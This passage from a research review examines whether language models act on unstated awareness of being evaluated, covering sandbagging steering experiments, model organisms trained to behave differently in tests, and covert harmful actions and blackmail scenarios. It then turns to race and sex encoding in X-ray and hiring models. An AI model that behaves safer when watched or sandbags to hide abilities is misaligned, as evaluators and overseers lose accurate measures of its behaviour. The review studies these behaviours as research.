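Aranguri and Bloom reached a different conclusion in 2026, stated in the title of their study, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. Their causal evidence came from one model, Kimi K2.5, on FORTRESS, a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety. Feng and colleagues cite the study as showing that editing a model's reasoning can reduce refusals.

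The benchmark is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the choice of model. Kimi K2.5 was also one of the eight models in the larger study, where inserting statements had almost no effect on its safety score. The models in that study rarely gave unsafe answers even without an inserted statement, so a statement about testing could do little to make them safer. FORTRESS may contain more requests that Kimi K2.5 could answer either safely or unsafely, where a small influence can change the answer.

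The content of the statements may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about an evaluation affect behaviour differently, and that models' compliance is related to whether they think the test concerns their capabilities. A model has a reason to help if it thinks the test measures its skill, and a reason to refuse if it thinks the test checks its safety. The larger study inserted a few general sentences on every benchmark, which may have had less effect than the specific ones a model writes itself.

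The two studies are compatible because verbalised awareness can make a model look safer on one benchmark even if it makes little difference on most others. The effect may not extend to other tests of the same model. In a scenario where it could resort to blackmail, Kimi K2.5 behaved similarly whether or not it verbalised awareness.

Reasoning about being tested also seems to affect covert behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes an experiment in which removing test awareness from a model's reasoning increased covert harmful actions and inserting it reduced them. As in the FORTRESS experiment, the model misbehaved often enough for a change in either direction to be visible.

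### Behaviour that continues without the statements

If a model acts on unverbalised awareness, removing every statement about tests should leave its behaviour in tests partly intact. Researchers have checked this with "model organisms", models they train to have the behaviour they want to study. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints to Python code more often when a prompt looked like a test. Type hints are harmless labels for the kind of data a variable holds, and here they are a visible sign that the model is acting on test awareness.

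The researchers then resampled the reasoning until they detected no statements about being tested. One model, based on Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0% more in tests than in matched deployment prompts. For a smaller model based on Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3%. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have missed both gaps. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models trained to believe that they should add type hints when being evaluated. It compared the models' extra type hints with what they wrote about testing, to measure how much of their awareness they left unstated.

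These models show that behaviour can depend on test awareness without any verbal sign of it. We can't infer from them how often this happens in ordinary models, because their training specifically rewarded or encouraged behaving differently in tests and in deployment. The gap between 7.0% and 65.3% suggests that hidden dependence varies with the model and how it was trained.

Ordinary models may rarely verbalise awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such statements in most of the open models it tested on scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. Verbalised awareness depended more on the task's plausibility than on the scenario's realism. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed the system prompt's instructions to reflect. An experiment that only inserts or removes statements of awareness would have few naturally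 occurring ones to study in such models.

Training can also change behaviour in tests without producing a recognisable thought about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that had learned how evaluations work behaved more safely even when they did not say they recognised a test. Such a model might have learned to be cautious with certain kinds of prompt. Steering against a direction built from sentences about testing could then miss the information the model uses.

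### What gentle steering can rule out

A model that recognises a test might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, for instance to hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. A small experiment from June 2026 tested whether a test-awareness direction caused sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It found no clear effect, but the steering was so weak that the result rules out very little.

The researcher used a prompt that made the model sandbag on 300 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The test-awareness direction came from prompts that varied purpose and format separately. On new prompts with matched formats, the direction distinguished tests from deployment with an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with 0.64 for controls such as random directions and prompt length.

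Before steering, the researcher set criteria for calling the direction a cause of sandbagging. Among them, accuracy had to differ by at least five percentage points between the strongest positive and negative steering, and the change had to be larger than random directions of the same size would produce. At layer 12, where the direction worked best on new prompts, steering changed accuracy by 1.8 points, or about five questions. The change had the expected sign, but about a fifth of the 24 random directions did as well.

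Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the change went the wrong way, and random directions had effects at least as large. Without the random directions for comparison, the size of the change might have looked like a strong result.

The null result at layer 12 is limited by how little the steering did. The researcher measured the change in the model's output on harmless prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was about 0.001 at the strongest setting. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any particular output can then change by at most

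√(0.001 / 2) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points on average. If the test questions responded no more than the harmless prompts did, steering from one extreme to the other could change the chance of sampling a correct answer by at most about 4.5 points. That is below the five points needed to count as an effect. (Accuracy can change more if the model always gives its most likely answer, because a tiny change can decide a near-tie.)

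The experiment therefore shows that small changes along this direction had no large effect on sandbagging in this model. Larger changes might have one, and the experiment could have tested them, since the model remained coherent at the strongest setting. Prompted sandbagging may also work differently from sandbagging that a model begins by itself, because a model given a reason to underperform may do so whether or not it recognises a test.

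The same experiment tested whether the direction could predict which questions the model would sandbag on. It did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 at layer 24. But the two methods for deciding which answers were sandbagged agreed on only 82 of 153 questions, so even a good predictor might have scored badly.

The biology result for Opus 4.6 is also null, but it is more informative than the Llama result because the edit was shown to affect the model's behaviour in other tests. Anthropic steered against test awareness, and also against refusal in case the model was withholding answers it considered dangerous. Neither changed accuracy significantly, even though the steering was close to the strongest the model could tolerate. However, Opus 4.6 may have remained partly aware that it was being tested, as it did in the blackmail test. The result is therefore evidence against sandbagging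 that depends heavily on the steered directions, but it cannot exclude every form of sandbagging.

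## Do models use the race and sex information they encode?

Chest X-ray models contain information about patients' race, but studies so far haven't shown that the models use it to diagnose disease. The evidence is stronger in hiring, where some language models change their decisions when a researcher changes only the name on a résumé. It is less certain that they are responding to race itself.

### Reading race from medical scans

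In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. On chest X-rays, the networks had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital. The researchers found no simple explanation. Age, sex, disease and body size together predicted race with an AUROC of only about 0.65. Networks could still recognise race in images so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

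Those networks had learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), also probed a network trained only to detect disease by retraining its output layer to predict race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The researchers concluded from these results that disease models were likely to use racial cues.

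Gichoya and colleagues also say in the 2022 paper that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They base this on the finding that networks can recognise race and on other studies that had found racial disparities in disease models. They acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities. They also did not test whether recognising race caused the known disparities, which could have other causes.

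### Three ways two tasks can be related

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a retrained output layer can't settle the question. They imagine a network that classifies objects by colour, and ask whether it also uses their shape. Suppose its next-to-last layer has two activations, x₁ and x₂. There are three scenarios:

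- **A: separate activations.** Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour needs only x₁, so a new output layer can't recover shape from what it has learned.
- **B: shared activations, different combinations.** Colour might depend on x₁ + x₂ and shape on x₁ − x₂. A new output layer can recover shape perfectly, although shape is irrelevant to the network's decisions about colour.
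- **C: correlated answers.** Colour and shape go together so closely that much the same combination of activations predicts both.

A high score for the new output layer rules out scenario A but doesn't distinguish B from C. If race shouldn't affect a diagnosis, a model in B may be safe, while one in C is a concern.

To show how little the score means, Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on four versions of DenseNet-121, using X-rays from the CheXpert collection. One network had learned to detect disease in all patients and another only in White patients. A third had learned from ImageNet's everyday photographs, and the last had random weights. These were the AUROCs for predicting race:

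| What the network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs wasn't trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned a link between race and disease. The network trained only on White patients can't have learned one either, because its data contained no differences between racial groups. Race could still be decoded about as well from both as from the ordinary disease model. The original result is therefore not evidence that disease training taught a network to extract race. But the ordinary model could still use racial information that any reasonable image network would preserve.

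### Training on race and disease together

Glocker and colleagues next trained one network with three output layers, for disease, race and sex. They reasoned that if race helped to detect disease, learning both together should improve disease detection, but it made almost no difference. On CheXpert, for example, the AUROC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in White patients was 0.86 with or without the extra tasks.

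Glocker and colleagues raise the objection that an ordinary disease model might already use race, in which case teaching it race explicitly would add nothing. They reply that race should then be about as decodable from the ordinary model as from the joint one, but the AUROC for decoding race from the ordinary model was about 0.17 lower. This shows that the ordinary model represents race less clearly, but it may still use race, because even a weak signal can affect a decision.

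In the joint network's activations, sex was clearest along the first main direction of variation, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. This resembles scenario B, since the network seems to keep the three kinds of information largely separate. However, the ordinary disease model's outputs still differed somewhat between racial groups, and the researchers warn that visual inspection can miss weak links.

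### The disparity that remained

Another way to look for a racial effect is to compare error rates. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that X-ray models wrongly labelled patients from under-served groups as healthy more often than other patients. Glocker and colleagues suspected that part of the difference came from the test data, in which racial groups differed in age and in how common each disease was. They resampled the test images so that the groups were balanced in age, disease rates and size.

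The table shows false positive rates, as percentages, at a threshold chosen so that the rate across all patients is 20%. For "no finding", a false positive means the model classified an ill patient as healthy.

| Label and dataset | Black, original | Black, resampled | White, original | White, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 23 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 25 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
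| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 16 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 15 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

Resampling removed most of the difference for "no finding", but not for pleural effusion. On the resampled CheXpert images, the model detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients. Its AUROC was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 versus 0.87). On MIMIC-CXR, the model again detected a smaller share of effusions in Black patients, but its AUROC was slightly higher for them.

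The remaining disparity could mean that the model uses race. It could also arise if Black patients' effusions tended to be smaller, or if doctors had recorded them less accurately, which resampling can't correct. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race directly or indirectly, but did not rule it out.

### Newer evidence from medical models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared 24 patient characteristics in six image models. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the activations that the characteristic linearly predicted. They then trained a new linear classifier to detect ten chest findings from what remained and measured how much worse it performed.

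| Characteristic | AUROC for decoding it | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these to decode but contributed almost nothing. Heart failure contributed the most, even though it was the hardest to decode. Kim and colleagues call the fall in accuracy a measure of "linear use", but they retrained the classifier, so the fall doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on the information. The removal was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still decode race with an AUROC of 0.91.

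The average gap in AUROC between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values was 0.069, and removing race hardly changed this kind of gap. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because AUROCs measured on several small groups will usually differ even if the model is equally good for all of them. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that models can be unfair without using race.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared performance gaps in 117 chest X-ray models with the gaps expected by chance. On MIMIC-CXR, the median gap in AUROC between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060, compared with 0.046 expected by chance. No model had a statistically significant AUROC gap on either MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. But false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. The median differences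 were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 images without the disease, respectively.

This pattern occurs when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution and 20% of these scores exceed the threshold. Adding 0.3 standard deviations to everyone's score in one group raises that group's false positive rate to 29%. Its AUROC stays the same because the order of patients within the group doesn't change.

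A model that directly added points for race would produce this result, but so would a model that ignored race and responded to some other difference between the groups' X-rays. Neither equal AUROCs nor unequal false positive rates therefore show whether a model uses race. Lotfinia and colleagues likewise say that their test doesn't identify the cause.

They found similar differences when the image network had random weights and only a linear classifier on top was trained to detect disease. Biased training of the image network can't explain these differences, but the classifier could still have learned to use race, which Glocker and colleagues had shown to be partly decodable from random networks.

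Other researchers compare models that encode race to different degrees. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) measures whether models that encode race more strongly also give less fair results. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) argues that encoding leads to fairness gaps. By contrast, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work in which disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on photographs. It infers that the disease models learned racial shortcuts at most to a minor degree. That inference has the same weakness as the one from *Reading Race*.

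A direct test would change a patient's apparent race in an X-ray, keep every sign of disease the same, and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Nobody knows how to make that edit reliably. Gichoya and colleagues couldn't trace race to any particular part of the image, and in most cases a ninth of the image was enough to predict it almost as well as the whole.

### Changing the name on a résumé

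Researchers can make a comparable edit to a job application. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

The same method works as an intervention on a language model's input. The auditor gives one fixed model both versions of a résumé and records whether it recommends an interview. If dᵢ(W) is 1 when the model recommends candidate i under a White-sounding name and 0 when it doesn't, and dᵢ(B) is the same for a Black-sounding name, the gap over n résumés is

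(1/n) × Σ [dᵢ(B) − dᵢ(W)].

A reliable gap shows that the model's decisions depend on the name, but they can also depend on it when the gap is zero. If a Black-sounding name gets ten candidates an interview and makes ten others lose theirs, the gap is zero even though the name changed 20 decisions. The auditor should also count how many decisions change with the name, and compare this with how many change when the auditor runs the same résumé through the model twice.

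The test doesn't isolate race, because a name may also suggest a person's sex, age, social class or family's country of origin. Some names are also rarer than others in a model's training text. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one name, but it doesn't separate race from class if the Black-sounding names are on average also associated with a different social class. An auditor could compare names that people associate with the same class but different races, and then names that differ only in class.

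Some recent results differ in direction from the 2004 experiment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models, each on 24,024 paired applications. The gap reversed between generations of models, with newer ones favouring Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

### Gaps that appeared in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps. They gave language models real résumés from people in information technology, with names and pronouns that indicated race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

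With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in all four open models the researchers tested. They then added realistic details, such as the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

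The gaps depended on details of the prompt that an employer might not expect to matter. Three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for only "yes" or "no". Asking for a brief explanation before the decision removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective. Deleting the diversity-related part of Meta's description made little difference.

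The same model could therefore appear to ignore race in one set of prompts and use it in another. The results also apply only to prompts that warned against discrimination, and those warnings may have drawn the models' attention to race.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the gaps. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had another model read them, but found no mention of race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and none of those explanations mentioned race or gender either. In one example, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", treating her military experience mainly as a strength. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly military and governmental.

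A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single pair like this could differ by chance. The gap across many résumés is stronger evidence that the names had an effect. An auditor who relied on the models' stated reasons would have missed that effect.

### What editing the race direction shows

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the gaps by editing the activations of the open models. They took a separate set of artificial prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending, and calculated the average difference in activations between the versions for each racial group. They did the same for sex. After rescaling the activations, this gave a direction u of length 1 for each attribute at each layer. The edit was

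h ← h − (h · u − b)u,

where h is the list of activations and b is halfway between the two groups' average values along u. Every candidate therefore had the same, neutral value along that direction. Setting the value to zero had made some models unable to give valid answers, whereas the halfway value did much less damage.

Applying this edit at every layer and token reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This is good evidence that the gaps depended on something the edit removed, though it may not have been race itself.

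The edit may also have removed information correlated with race, as LEACE did when it changed model A by erasing a feature that A didn't use. If Black-sounding names also suggest a particular social class, for example, the edit would probably shrink the gap even in a model that responded only to class.

Besides changing the gaps, the edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. In the realistic setting, it raised the model's average acceptance rate by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by raising the lower group would increase the average by only six points. Closing an equally large gap for sex in the same way could add about six more, which still would not account for the full rise. Other models' averages changed less, and Gemma-2 27B's hardly changed.

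Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the edit worked on more than names. They removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students, signalled a White one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit reduced this preference too, although its directions came from prompts that didn't mention those colleges.

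Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also indicate prestige, region or academic focus, but they consider the edit's success their strongest evidence that race was responsible. Its success does make some other explanations less likely. For instance, how a model responds to rare names has no obvious connection with how it responds to colleges. But both names and colleges might suggest social class, or that a candidate has overcome disadvantage. Morehouse is also a men's college, so mentioning it reveals sex as well as race.

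A more specific test would use pairs of colleges that differ in prestige or region but have similar proportions of Black students. If the race edit did not change the models' preferences between those colleges, it would be more plausible that the edit removed race in particular. If it eliminated those preferences too, the original result would be much weaker evidence about race. For now, the experiment supports the claim that these models use information that distinguishes Black-sounding from White-sounding names, and that some of this information is also associated with colleges.

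### Why deleting the attribute isn't enough

An employer might try to avoid the problem by removing names and any mention of race or sex, but the model could still use proxies for race and sex. The same difficulty arose in the COMPAS analysis.

Such proxies are common. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 résumés for Singapore. The variants had no names, but they included languages, hobbies and activities typical of different groups. Across 18 language models, the listed languages alone were enough to infer a candidate's ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to infer gender. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone.

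A model can learn such proxies when it is trained on biased decisions. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, consider a model that learns from human ratings in which women received lower scores than equally qualified men. Other words can still indicate gender after names and pronouns are removed.

Some bias can survive even after an employer deletes gender from the data. Suppose half the applicants are women, and past raters took 20 points off every woman's score. A certain hobby, unrelated to ability, appears on 80% of women's résumés and 20% of men's. Someone with the hobby has an 80% chance of being a woman, so the most accurate prediction of the old ratings without gender takes off 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. For someone without the hobby, it takes off 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

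- Women lose an average of 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 4 = 13.6 points.
- Men lose an average of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points.

The gap has fallen from 20 points to 7.2. Changing an applicant's recorded gender would not affect the score, because the model never receives it, so a test that swaps only names or gender labels would find no bias. But changing the hobby would change the score by 12 points, and some men would now lose points for having a hobby more common among women.

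The auditor also has to change the suspected proxies, separately and together. Removing every possible proxy is rarely practical, because some are also relevant to the decision. For example, speaking a particular language may indicate ethnicity but also be a skill the job requires.

### Different treatment and unequal outcomes

Whether a proxy is acceptable is partly a legal question, and the law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race" or sex, among other characteristics. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. The Act also covers cases in which race or sex was "a motivating factor" but not the only one.

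The British equivalent is direct discrimination, which section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 defines as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Under section 23, there must be no material difference between the circumstances of the people being compared. A paired-résumé test is designed to make this kind of comparison by changing the attribute and keeping the qualifications the same. Reliance is the relevant measure, but it may not be enough to prove a claim of different treatment, because a court also has to decide who acted and why.

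Disparate impact concerns the results of a rule that applies to everyone. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general tests. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate and had no demonstrated connection with job performance. The court held that they could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Title VII now explicitly requires an employer whose practice causes a disparate impact to show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Even then, the employer can be liable if it refuses to adopt an equally suitable alternative with less impact.

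Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act similarly covers indirect discrimination, where a general rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The employer has a defence if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, but it cannot repeal the statute.

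An auditor measures disparate impact by comparing groups' selection rates among real applicants. US federal guidelines from 1978 set a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If a model selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio is 0.6, well below four-fifths. If it selects 90% and 78%, the gap is still 12 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.87. The percentage-point gap from a paired test can't replace this calculation, because real applicants differ in more than their names.

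Either measure can show a difference between groups when the other shows none. The model that penalises a hobby never receives an applicant's gender, but it may select far fewer women. Another model might favour Black-sounding names and also penalise long commutes, which in some cities would affect more Black applicants. If the two effects cancelled out, selection rates would be equal even though the model treated otherwise identical applicants differently because of their names.

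*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits must include a test for disparate impact, so an employer could complete the required test without learning whether its tool responds to an applicant's race or sex.

The distinction also limits how an employer can correct a disparity. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the decision threshold for each patient group before retraining a model, and a hospital might reasonably use different thresholds to equalise error rates. In hiring, Title VII expressly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for employment tests on the basis of race or sex. Different cutoffs would reduce unequal outcomes by making the decision depend directly on race or sex.
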